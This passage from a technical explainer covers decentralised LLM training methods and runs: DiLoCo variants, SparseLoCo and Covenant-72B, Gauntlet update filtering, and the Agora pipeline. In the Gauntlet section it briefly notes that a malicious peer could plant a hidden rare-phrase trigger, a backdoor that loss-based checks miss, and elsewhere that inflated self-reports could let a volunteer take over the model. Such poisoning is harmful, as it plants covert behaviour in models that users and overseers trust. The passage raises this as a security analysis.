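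The team also made the direct comparison needed to judge the nanochat result, by putting three of its 5-billion-parameter models through the same later training. The scores were:

| Pretraining | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 21.4% | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| Decoupled | 18.6% | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Decoupled, with simulated failures | 18.3% | 28.7% | 22.0% |

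Neither decoupled model showed any sign of the collapse that Acker and colleagues reported. Both did worse on knowledge and better on mathematics, but their GSM8K scores were almost seven points apart, so differences of a few points may be noise. This is the best evidence so far that a well-tuned version of DiLoCo leaves a model fit for later training, although it comes from the method's developers.

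Compressing updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%. The team did not try more elaborate compression schemes.

### Mixed and temporary chips

Companies often own several generations of chips that run at different speeds. To test this, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four learners on one type of TPU (Google's own AI chip) and four on another. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added random speed differences of 10%.

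| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learners | No | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| 1 learner | No | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| 1 learner | Yes | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Waiting for all eight learners wasted 16% of the time. Proceeding as soon as one had reported wasted none but produced a much worse model, because the syncer often updated a fragment using a single learner. The grace window solved this problem without leaving any chips idle.

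These speed differences are small compared with those in volunteer computing, where one machine might be ten times faster than another. The weighting formula would let a very slow machine take part, but nobody has shown that such a machine would contribute anything useful.

Another experiment added chips that were available only part of the time, as they might be at night when a company's services are less busy. The run started with four learners and grew to as many as 16 at times. The total computation stayed the same, and half of it was done while the extra learners were available. With 16 learners, the reported training time fell to 62% of the original, and benchmark scores did not get worse. Data-parallel training took 80% of the original time with the same extra chips, and it became slower when only a few were added.

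The reported times for Decoupled DiLoCo almost exactly match a calculation that assumes extra learners cause no delay. Under that assumption, doing half the work at normal speed and half at four times that speed takes 62.5% of the normal time. The reported times are therefore better read as a best case than as evidence of how well the system handles learners joining and leaving in practice.

### A run across four US regions

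Google has also tested the method between distant data centres, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get from existing networks.

The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre, because each synchronisation fitted within a single training step. Google says it was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distance, but the team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large data-parallel run would arrange for more bandwidth. The published results for this run cover speed but not model quality.

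The widely quoted bandwidth figures come from a separate simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centres. Data-parallel training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep chips computing 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84. The lower figure is still 14 times a typical home upload speed, although the simulation assumes very fast sites that complete a step every second.

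### Why this suits companies better than volunteers

Decoupled DiLoCo solves some problems that volunteers would have, such as machines that fail or disappear. But each of its learners runs on a large share of one company's hardware. If a company has enough chips for 64 replicas and divides them among eight learners, each learner gets enough chips for eight replicas, far more than a volunteer with one graphics card could supply.

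Like basic DiLoCo, the design requires trusting the learners. The syncer weights each learner by what that learner reports about its own work. By the formula above, a learner that claimed ten times as many tokens as it had processed would receive a hundred times the weight. This is not a problem when one company runs every machine, but a malicious volunteer could use it to take over the model. Every learner also depends on the central syncer, which somebody has to run.

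Other researchers are trying to reduce waiting without a central syncer. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* splits synchronisation into one part that runs in the background and another that briefly stops training to bring the replicas closer together. It made better use of chips than DiLoCo on slow connections, but was tested only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

### Multi-site training at ten gigawatts

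The main reason for multi-site training is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

Some companies already train this way. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though it's unclear how many or how far apart they were. It also quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

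In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a hypothetical training run that uses 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of dedicated fibre connects the sites.

| Part of the plan | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips | About 3.7 million GPUs |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days |
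| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion used per token |
| Computing time per step | 4.8 seconds |
| Time per synchronisation | About 0.22 seconds |
| Bandwidth between neighbouring sites | 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second |
| Cost of the network | $410 million |
| Cost of building the data centres, without the chips | About $90 billion |

This run would use 100 times as much training compute as Grok 4, with ordinary data parallelism and none of the low-bandwidth methods described above. Even if computing stopped during synchronisation, training would take only about 5% longer. By contrast, Epoch AI calculates that an office internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could synchronise a model of at most 560 million parameters within a second.

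A company on this scale therefore doesn't need DiLoCo to save money on bandwidth. The whole network would cost less than 1% as much as building the data centres, and most of that would go on laying the cable, which even a slower network would need. Coping with failures may be a better reason to use it. Epoch AI's calculation does not model the failure of individual chips, which would be frequent with 3.7 million of them. In Google's simulation of 2.4 million chips, elastic data-parallel training had a goodput of 40%, compared with 86% for Decoupled DiLoCo with 16 learners. Real chips may well fail less often than in the simulation, which would narrow the gap.

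Epoch AI expects companies to first expand single sites to several gigawatts, and to spread a training run across many sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. Long links add points of failure and make the software more complicated. Each site needs its own permits and workers, and fibre that crosses state lines needs additional permits. A single site can also run any future training method, including ones that need far more communication.

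The main argument for training across many sites is access to power. Grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for connections of 200 megawatts or more, and utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI concludes that companies needing more than 10 gigawatts will prefer a network of sites that each use between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

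## SparseLoCo and the Covenant-72B run

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, to train the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B with participants it had not approved in advance. They joined through a blockchain and earned cryptocurrency for useful work. Google's versions of DiLoCo, by contrast, rely on machines that one company owns and trusts. Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative pretraining run over the internet to date.

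SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's infrequent synchronisation with top-k sparsification and 2-bit quantisation.

### The algorithm

Covenant's papers call each participant a peer. Every peer holds a full replica of the model and keeps an error-feedback store, e. In one round, peer i does the following:

1. It copies the shared weights, θ, and trains on its own data for H inner steps with AdamW. This gives it the weights θᵢ.
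2. It computes its pseudo-gradient: **Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ**
3. It shrinks its store slightly and adds the pseudo-gradient: **eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ**
4. It takes the k largest entries from each chunk of 4,096 and quantises them: **sᵢ = Q(top-k(eᵢ))**
5. It sends sᵢ and subtracts it from the store: **eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ**
6. It downloads the other peers' updates and applies the average of all n: **θ ← θ − α(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n**

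Covenant-72B used H = 30, k = 64 and β = 0.95. The outer learning rate, α, was 1 for most of the run.

Two bits allow only four values, so the peer chooses them separately for each weight matrix. It finds the mean and standard deviation of the selected entries and divides the range within six standard deviations of the mean into four equal bins. It then sends the average value of each bin once, followed by a 2-bit bin number for every entry. In a test on a 512-million-parameter model, 2-bit values gave the same loss as full precision (2.70), but 1-bit values gave a much higher loss (4.79).

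### Replacing the outer momentum

SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, although DiLoCo performs much worse without it. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), who introduce SparseLoCo in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, argue that the error-feedback store does a similar job.

The store and momentum are both decaying sums of past pseudo-gradients. Suppose one entry of a peer's pseudo-gradient is 0.02 in every round, too small to be sent. After ten rounds, the store holds about 0.16 for that entry, eight times its value in a single round. An entry that alternates between 0.02 and −0.02 never builds up. Like momentum, the store therefore gives more weight to directions in which the model keeps moving.

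To test this explanation, Sarfi and colleagues modified DiLoCo so that each replica kept its own outer momentum. This change alone makes no mathematical difference, because the average of the replicas' momenta equals the shared momentum. They then deleted the largest quarter of each replica's momentum entries after every round, much as SparseLoCo removes what it has just sent. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without outer momentum. The remaining entries were evidently enough to provide the benefit of outer momentum.

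Adding top-k to DiLoCo while keeping the outer momentum worked badly, with or without error feedback. The team suspects that momentum kept repeating the few large entries top-k selected, so they dominated later updates.

If the explanation is right, sending too much should also raise the loss, because it empties the store. In a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 100 steps between synchronisations, the loss was 3.03 when replicas sent 6% or 12% of their entries, but 3.17 when they sent half.

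The two mechanisms differ, though, in how much of each pseudo-gradient they eventually apply. With DiLoCo's usual settings, momentum applies each one repeatedly, for a total of about seven times its original size, while SparseLoCo's store releases each amount only once. The resemblance may therefore be only part of why SparseLoCo works.

### How the savings multiply

A chunk of 4,096 entries takes 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. Covenant's peers sent 64 entries per chunk, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position:

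**(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × (2 + 12)) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146**

Lidin and colleagues report 146-fold compression, which shrinks each Covenant-72B update from 291 GB to about 2 GB. Synchronising every 30 steps raises the saving to about 4,400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step, or 2,200-fold compared with 16-bit gradients.

In the DeepSeek-V3 example, a peer with a home connection would need about 41 minutes to upload each update. Uploads over roughly 7,800 rounds would take seven months, compared with 5,000 years of transfers under the naive method. This is the first method discussed here that makes upload time practical for such a large model, but the estimate excludes downloads, which are the bigger problem.

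Sending the positions more compactly would shrink the updates further. Sarfi and colleagues later designed an encoding that takes 8.9 bits per position when sending 32 entries per chunk and 6.6 bits when sending 128. It adds negligible delay. Covenant sends 64 entries per chunk, so a similar encoding would probably make its updates about 30% smaller.

### Comparisons with DiLoCo and DeMo

The main comparison used a model with 512 million parameters, 10 billion training tokens and eight replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronised every 15 steps. The percentages show the share of entries sent:

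| Method | Sent per synchronisation | Synchronisations | Total sent per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, synchronous | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| DeMo, 3.12% | 40 MB | 2,445 | 98 GB | 2.86 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

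SparseLoCo at 3.12% almost matched synchronous training while sending about 900 times less data. It also beat DiLoCo while sending 30 times less.

The DiLoCo baseline may be weaker than it should be. Its loss is 2.6% higher than with synchronous training. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of 1.7% for a model of similar size with eight replicas, even though they synchronised half as often. One possible reason is that Sarfi and colleagues used a fixed batch of 4.2 million tokens, while Charles and colleagues used the best batch size for each method.

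SparseLoCo also has to send more entries to keep its advantage when replicas synchronise less often. Covenant sent 1.56% of entries. In the tests on the 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas, SparseLoCo with that share beat DiLoCo when replicas synchronised every 15 steps (2.74 against 2.76) but lost to it when they synchronised every 50 (2.89 against 2.81). With a gap of 250 steps and twice as much training data, SparseLoCo had to send at least a quarter of its entries to beat DiLoCo. Developers therefore can't expect the full saving from both very rare synchronisation and very sparse updates.

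More replicas still raise the loss, although less than with DiLoCo. With 50 steps between synchronisations, the best results were:

| Method | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, synchronous | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |

With 32 replicas, SparseLoCo's loss is 7% above that of synchronous training. Charles and colleagues estimate that doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3%, so this penalty is very roughly equivalent to losing four fifths of the computation. The penalty seems to be smaller for larger models. With 16 replicas and the same gap, it was 4% for the model with 512 million parameters and 0.9% for one with 2 billion.

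Sarfi and colleagues also combined SparseLoCo with Streaming DiLoCo, dividing a 1-billion-parameter model into three fragments. This cut each burst of traffic to a third of its size without changing the loss.

### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant-72B is a dense model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web text. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

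The team used updates from at most 20 peers in each round, and the average was 16.9. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 blockchain identities that contributed updates over the whole run. They treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can change hands. But one owner can also register several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

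The team expected each peer to have at least eight B200s, a type of data-centre GPU, or at least 160 in a full round. A replica of this size needs about 1,160 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, as much as nearly 50 home graphics cards with 24 GB each. Joining required no approval, but in practice participants had to own or rent a large server.

Covenant AI also controlled the training itself, choosing the model, data and training schedule, and adjusting the schedule during the run. When fewer peers took part than planned, the team held the inner learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run. Later, the loss stopped improving, and the team found that lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

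The table compares the finished model with two models that other developers trained in data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (2023) and LLM360's K2. The compute figures follow from the usual formula:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion parameters) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
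| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| PIQA | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |

Covenant-72B scored higher than both other models on MMLU and ARC-Easy and lower than both on the last four tests. Its overall performance is comparable to theirs, which no earlier model trained over the internet had achieved at this size.

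Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data, tokenisers and training recipes. They attribute the lower scores mainly to these differences rather than to the training method, but the differences could also explain the higher scores. The MMLU result depends heavily on the final annealing phase, which used 14 billion tokens of selected data, about a quarter of it instructions with answers. Before this phase, the model scored 62.5%, below both of the others.

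The team then fine-tuned the model for conversation in the ordinary way rather than over the network. The chat version scored 67.4% on MMLU and 63.9% on GSM8K, compared with 67.9% and 79.0% for K2's chat version, but it was better at following precise instructions. These results are further evidence that pretraining with a DiLoCo-like method doesn't prevent a model from learning in later stages of training.

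Being comparable with LLaMA-2 is now a modest standard. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have happily used in 2023 or 2024 but that seems somewhat old-fashioned in 2026.

### How Gauntlet filters updates

Because anyone could send updates, Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to reject useless or harmful ones. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own token, TAO. As CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* explains, Bittensor consists of many subnets, each for a particular AI task. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Covenant's subnet, number 3, was called Templar.

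In each round, a validator scores the peers as follows:

1. It checks that updates arrive on time and in the right format. Each peer also sends a few of its weights, which show whether its copy of the model has fallen out of step with the shared one.
2. It picks a few peers at random and applies a scaled-down version of each one's update to the model separately. The peer's score is the loss on random text before the update minus the loss after it.
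3. It ranks these peers by score and uses the ranking to update their long-term ratings, with a system designed for multiplayer games. Raw scores vary too much between rounds to be compared directly.
4. It tests whether each peer has done its own work. Every peer has to train on particular pieces of text, so its update should usually improve the model more on those pieces than on random text. An update copied from another peer would not show this pattern.
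5. It combines the results into an overall score, which determines each peer's pay and whether its update enters the average.

The scoring rewards large contributors. In the original version, a peer's pay depended on the square of the margin between its score and the lowest score, so a peer with twice the margin earned four times as much. This was meant to encourage someone with ten GPUs to run them as one strong peer rather than ten weak ones.

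Lidin and colleagues first tested Gauntlet on a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, using DeMo as the optimiser. Validators tested five peers per round, and the average included updates from the 15 highest-scoring peers. For Covenant-72B, the team also scaled updates relative to their median size. This counters the simple attack described for DiLoCo, in which one node sends an update 100 times too large.

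In the 72B run, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and filtering left about 30% of submissions unused. Some had failed the checks, but the team also kept spare peers so that it could quickly replace any that dropped out.

Gauntlet also moves trust from the peers to the validator. In the implementation that Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the largest deposit of tokens chooses which peers count and supplies the saved copies of the model. Whoever controls that validator could therefore decide what the model learns. The researchers say future versions could decentralise these functions. The system also depends on a cloud company, because every update passes through its storage.

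The tests can catch only harm that affects the loss. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected, and that a bad update may get through before the sender's rating falls. For example, a peer could do its assigned work honestly while training the model to respond in a particular way to a rare phrase. This would hardly change the loss on random text, and it wouldn't show up in the benchmark scores either.

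### The reported network speed

Lidin and colleagues report that synchronising 20 peers took 70 seconds on average, with no peer downloading faster than 500 megabits per second or uploading faster than 110. Since each round had 20 minutes of computing, peers would have spent about 94.5% of the time computing. But these figures don't fit the size of the updates:

| Task | Data | Time at the stated speed |
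|---|---|---|
| Upload one update | 2 GB (16 gigabits) | 2.4 minutes |
| Download 19 updates | 38 GB (302 gigabits) | 10 minutes |

The upload alone would take twice as long as the reported total. If peers started downloading only after everyone had finished uploading, synchronisation would take about 12.5 minutes and the share of time spent computing would fall to 62%. If uploads and downloads overlapped completely, synchronisation would still take ten minutes.

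There are several possible explanations:

- **The storage service.** Peers uploaded their updates to Cloudflare, a company with servers around the world, and downloaded the others from there. This saves a peer from uploading its update 19 times, but all 19 downloads still have to pass through its own connection.
- **Overlap with computing.** Peers could hide the transfers if they kept training while data was in transit. But the published algorithm needs the combined update before the next round can start, and Lidin and colleagues count everything outside the 20-minute computing window as communication.
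- **Better compression.** Even with the theoretical minimum of 7.36 bits per position, the downloads would take almost seven minutes.
- **A mistake in the units.** At 500 megabytes per second, the downloads would take 76 seconds, and at 110 megabytes per second the upload would take 18. This comes much closer to the reported time.

An earlier run with an 8-billion-parameter model supports the same conclusion. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 12 seconds with 15 peers at the same connection speeds. Assuming the same compression, the transfers would take about 65 seconds if the speeds are in megabits per second, but 8 seconds if they are in megabytes per second.

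Sarfi and colleagues add that the 70 seconds came from test measurements on one node and again give the speeds in megabits, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The most plausible explanation is a mistake in the units, though this is a guess. Downloading this much data in 70 seconds would require more than 4 gigabits per second, a speed typical of data centres. The run is therefore poor evidence that peers with 500-megabit connections could train such a model with little waiting.

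Slower synchronisation would have made the run longer but not impossible. The run's 6,190 rounds would take about 91 days if each synchronisation took 70 seconds, and 140 days if each took 12.5 minutes.

The 94.5% figure also doesn't measure how fast the chips worked during the computing window. Each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens in those 20 minutes, which works out to roughly a quarter of the peak speed of eight B200s for 16-bit arithmetic. Some peers may have finished early and waited for the fixed window to end.

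### Downloads grow with the number of peers

SparseLoCo has the same weakness as other top-k methods, because every peer downloads every other peer's update. With N peers and updates of 2 GB, each peer has to download 2 × (N − 1) GB per round:

| Peers | Download per peer | Time at 500 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 GB | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 197 GB | 53 minutes |
| 192 | 380 GB | 1 hour 41 minutes |
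| 1,000 | 2 TB | 8 hours 50 minutes |

The 192 in the table is the maximum number of miners in a Bittensor subnet, according to CVJ.CH. At around 74 peers, each peer would already download as much data as in a ring all-reduce with 8-bit numbers, the method INTELLECT-1 used. Above that, SparseLoCo's compression still reduces uploads compared with that method, but not downloads.

As with DeMo, a central server could solve this by adding up the updates and sending every peer the result. At 8 bits per parameter, the combined update for Covenant-72B would be 73 GB and take 19 minutes to download, however many peers took part. That is more data than the separate updates from 20 peers, but far less than those from 1,000. The server could also compress the combined update again, though this might reduce accuracy. Peers would have to trust the server's arithmetic, but any peer with enough bandwidth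 could check it, since the individual updates are available to all of them.

Sarfi and colleagues suggest adding up overlapping entries as updates pass around a ring, or using an all-reduce designed for sparse data. They also point out that SparseLoCo can use an ordinary ring all-reduce, which loses the smaller messages but keeps the lower loss.

Other changes would help less. Overlapping communication with computation would let a 500-megabit connection receive about 37 updates during each 20-minute window, enough for 38 peers. Longer rounds would allow more time for downloads, but they require denser updates and raise the loss. Organisers can limit the number of peers by requiring each one to have more hardware, as Covenant did, but this excludes the small contributors a volunteer project would need.

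### After the run

Soon afterwards, on 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a supposedly decentralised network. TAO fell by 15% before partly recovering.

Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets, restricted its moderation rights and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The dispute remains unresolved. Participants could join the run without permission, but the network it depended on was less open. CVJ.CH describes the underlying blockchain as controlled by the Opentensor Foundation, and Steeves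 was affiliated with that foundation when he co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

Covenant AI continued to do research, and the July 2026 version of the SparseLoCo paper still lists the company as the employer of two authors. There is no sign so far of a larger training run.

Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 as Teutonic within days, according to *Teutonic is live* from the Bittensor community outlet TAO Daily. He announced that it would train a trillion-parameter model. Teutonic replaced SparseLoCo and Gauntlet with a contest between complete models. Miners download the current best model, train it however they like and submit the result. If the new model's loss is reliably lower, it replaces the current best. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* presents the freedom to use any hardware as the main advantage over Templar.

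This approach needs very little communication, but it doesn't pool computing power the way DiLoCo does. Each improvement comes from one miner's machines, and the work behind losing entries is wasted. In one contest, which ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the Hugging Face page for the resulting model.

The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters, far short of a trillion. Its developers report an average of 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. But nobody has independently reproduced these scores, and the developers have not documented the training data or published a check of whether it contained benchmark questions. The total computation is also unknown, so the result can't show how far open participation has closed the gap with the largest developers.

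## Agora and models split across volunteers' machines

Home graphics cards have too little memory for runs such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, in which every participant holds a full copy of the model. DeDLOC, an earlier volunteer system that Diskin and colleagues published in 2021, had the same requirement.

The company Pluralis Research avoids this by dividing the model among participants. Its system, Agora, uses pipeline parallelism, so each machine holds only a few consecutive layers. In May and June 2026, Pluralis used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, partly on graphics cards supplied by outside contributors. At 16 bytes per parameter, a full replica of the model needs about 138 GB of memory. One contributor's share was four layers with about 0.9 billion parameters, which need less than 15 GB.

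### Routing text through the stages

Agora's design is closest to that of SWARM (Ryabinin et al., 2023). Both divide the model into groups of consecutive layers, called stages, and give each stage to several machines. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) reports that SWARM trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over internet-grade connections. It estimates that training models of this size over links of 200 megabits per second is slower by about a factor of two.

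Agora has two kinds of machine. Workers have a GPU and hold one stage each. Trainers hold no part of the model and need no GPU, but they direct the traffic. As Avraham and colleagues describe it, a sequence of 4,096 tokens passes through the system as follows:

1. A trainer sends the sequence to a worker in the first stage, which returns its activations.
2. The trainer passes these activations to a worker in the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss.
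3. The trainer then visits the same workers in reverse order. Each one receives its original input again, together with the gradient from the stage after it, and returns a gradient for the stage before it.
4. Each worker adds up the gradients for its own layers. When the workers in a stage have processed 2,048 sequences between them, each one updates its own weights.

Workers repeat the forward pass when the gradient arrives instead of storing activations from the first one. This takes extra computation but saves memory, and it makes it easier to replace a worker that disappears.

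Trainers send more sequences to faster workers and skip those that stop responding, so a slow worker doesn't hold up the others as it would in basic DiLoCo.

### Computing grows faster than traffic

The drawback of pipeline parallelism is the amount of data workers must exchange. Without compression, a worker in the middle of Pluralis-8B would receive three 671-megabit packages for each sequence (one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass) and send two. At 200 megabits per second, receiving the three packages would take ten seconds.

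SWARM's designers argued that this problem shrinks as models grow. It depends on the model's width, the number of values that the model uses to represent each token between layers. A layer has roughly 12 × width² parameters, so doubling the width quadruples the computation. The activations contain one value per token for each unit of width, so they only double:

**computation per stage ∝ layers × width²**

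**traffic per boundary ∝ width**

The table applies this to the forward pass of a stage with four layers. It assumes a graphics card that achieves 50 trillion operations per second in practice, a connection of 200 megabits per second and no compression:

| Width | Parameters in the stage | Time to compute | Time to send activations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 (Pluralis-8B) | 1.3 billion | 0.2 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 16 |
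| 10,240 | 5 billion | 0.8 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 8 |
| 20,480 | 20 billion | 3.3 seconds | 13.4 seconds | 4 |

On cards with a fixed amount of memory, wider models increase the time spent sending relative to the time spent computing. Doubling the width would halve that ratio if each stage kept the same number of layers, but the stage would need four times as much memory, and one with 20 billion parameters would not fit on any home graphics card. Volunteers with the same cards would have to hold fewer layers each. A single layer of width 10,240 has as many parameters as four layers of width 5,120, so it takes the same time to compute, but its activations are twice as large and take twice as long to send.

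Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that limited memory forces larger models into more stages. They still calculate that the ratio improves with width, but this holds only if each stage keeps the same number of layers. The scaling argument is sound for participants who get larger machines as the model grows. It doesn't help much with a fixed stock of home graphics cards.

### Compressing the activations

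At its current size, Agora cannot run without compression. Pluralis uses a method called subspace networks, which cuts the traffic between stages about 100-fold.

In a transformer, each token starts as a list of numbers (5,120 in Pluralis-8B), and each layer adds its output to this list. The method relies on this addition. If every layer could add only multiples of one fixed pattern, a single number would be enough to describe everything the layers had added.

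For example, a list of four numbers might start as (3, 0, 1, 2), with (1, 1, 1, 1) as the pattern. The first layer adds the pattern twice and the second subtracts it once, giving (4, 1, 2, 3). The sender transmits the number 1. The next machine can work out the starting list from the token alone, so it adds the pattern once to that list and recovers (4, 1, 2, 3) exactly.

Pluralis-8B uses about 51 patterns instead of one, so a machine sends 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. This reduces the 671 megabits to under 7. Gradients on the way back shrink by the same factor. To keep every layer within these patterns, Pluralis writes each output matrix as a product:

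**W = Z × Uᵀ**

Here U contains the 51 patterns, which all the stages share, and training adjusts only the much smaller matrix Z. An earlier version stored the full matrix W and removed everything outside the patterns after every step. The new version gave the same loss in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model and made the middle stages about 35% smaller.

Avraham and colleagues call the compression lossless, meaning that the receiver recovers exactly what the sender had. But the restriction also changes the model, which might learn less as a result. Each layer can write in only 51 of 5,120 directions, and Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, whereas an unrestricted version would have about 12 billion.

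The published comparisons provide little evidence about how much harm this restriction does. The centralised run that Pluralis used as a reference for the 8B model had the same restriction, so comparing the two can't reveal any harm it causes. The 1-billion-parameter model also matched a centralised run over about 10,000 steps, but Avraham and colleagues don't specify whether that run had the restriction too. A full-length comparison with an ordinary transformer would settle the question.

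The number of patterns may not have to grow much in larger models. The 1-billion-parameter model used 40 patterns at a width of 2,048, and Pluralis-8B used 51 at two and a half times that width. If this continued, wider models would need little extra traffic, which would largely remove the memory objection to the scaling argument. The team points out that two models are too few to establish a trend.

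### Keeping copies of a stage in agreement

Several workers hold copies of the same stage, and each updates its weights using only its own gradients, so the copies diverge, as replicas do in DiLoCo. In Node0, an earlier public run, Pluralis synchronised compressed gradients at every step, and waiting for synchronisation became the main bottleneck.

For Pluralis-8B, the company switched to averaging weights with a method called AsyncSPARTA. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average a different 5% of their weights, so they cover every weight once in 400 steps. A contributor sends about 1,450 megabits each time. Since a step took about 50 seconds, this averages about 1.5 megabits per second.

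Workers keep training while the averaging takes place, so they can't simply replace their weights with the average when it arrives. That would erase what they had learned in the meantime. They apply the difference instead:

**new weight = current weight + (average − weight when the round began)**

Suppose a weight was 1.00 when the round began and the average turns out to be 0.98. The worker has since moved the weight to 1.03, so it subtracts 0.02 and continues from 1.01.

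Because the copies differ, the same worker must handle both the forward and backward passes. A different worker would repeat the forward pass with slightly different weights and compute the wrong gradient. In a test with the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing workers independently for the two passes raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps, which is a very large difference.

Averaging also limits how many workers can share a stage. During the 8B run, the last stage was the slowest, but Pluralis didn't add machines to it because more copies would have drifted further apart. The run had about 16 workers per stage. If that were the limit, a network of 1,600 volunteers would need 100 stages, and each sequence would make a separate trip between trainer and worker for every stage in both directions.

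### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis trained the model on 500 billion tokens of educational web text between 14 May and 23 June 2026. For the first 5,000 steps it used only its own machines. It then admitted contributors who had a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

Training the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens). Pluralis measured slightly more, 3.1 × 10^22. The run used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B used nearly 20 times as much as this run, and Grok 4 is estimated to have used almost 20,000 times as much.

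Over the run, 330 contributor nodes took part, but the system allowed only about 60 at once. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, as some left and came back repeatedly. The average stay was about three days. Demand exceeded the number of places, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join never got in.

A new worker took about seven hours to start contributing fully, nearly a tenth of an average stay. It first downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was already out of date. For 400 steps it only received averaged weights, and for another 100 it processed text without contributing to the average. The team saw no significant jumps in the loss when new workers joined.

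The mix of graphics cards changed during the run. By late June, only about 40% of the contributors' machines connected at any one time used a consumer RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and the data-centre L40S had become the most common card.

The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the combined peak speed of its chips, it was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s that other developers had used for a similar model. By that comparison, the network did the work of about 26 H100s, or three to four of the eight-GPU servers that INTELLECT-1 used.

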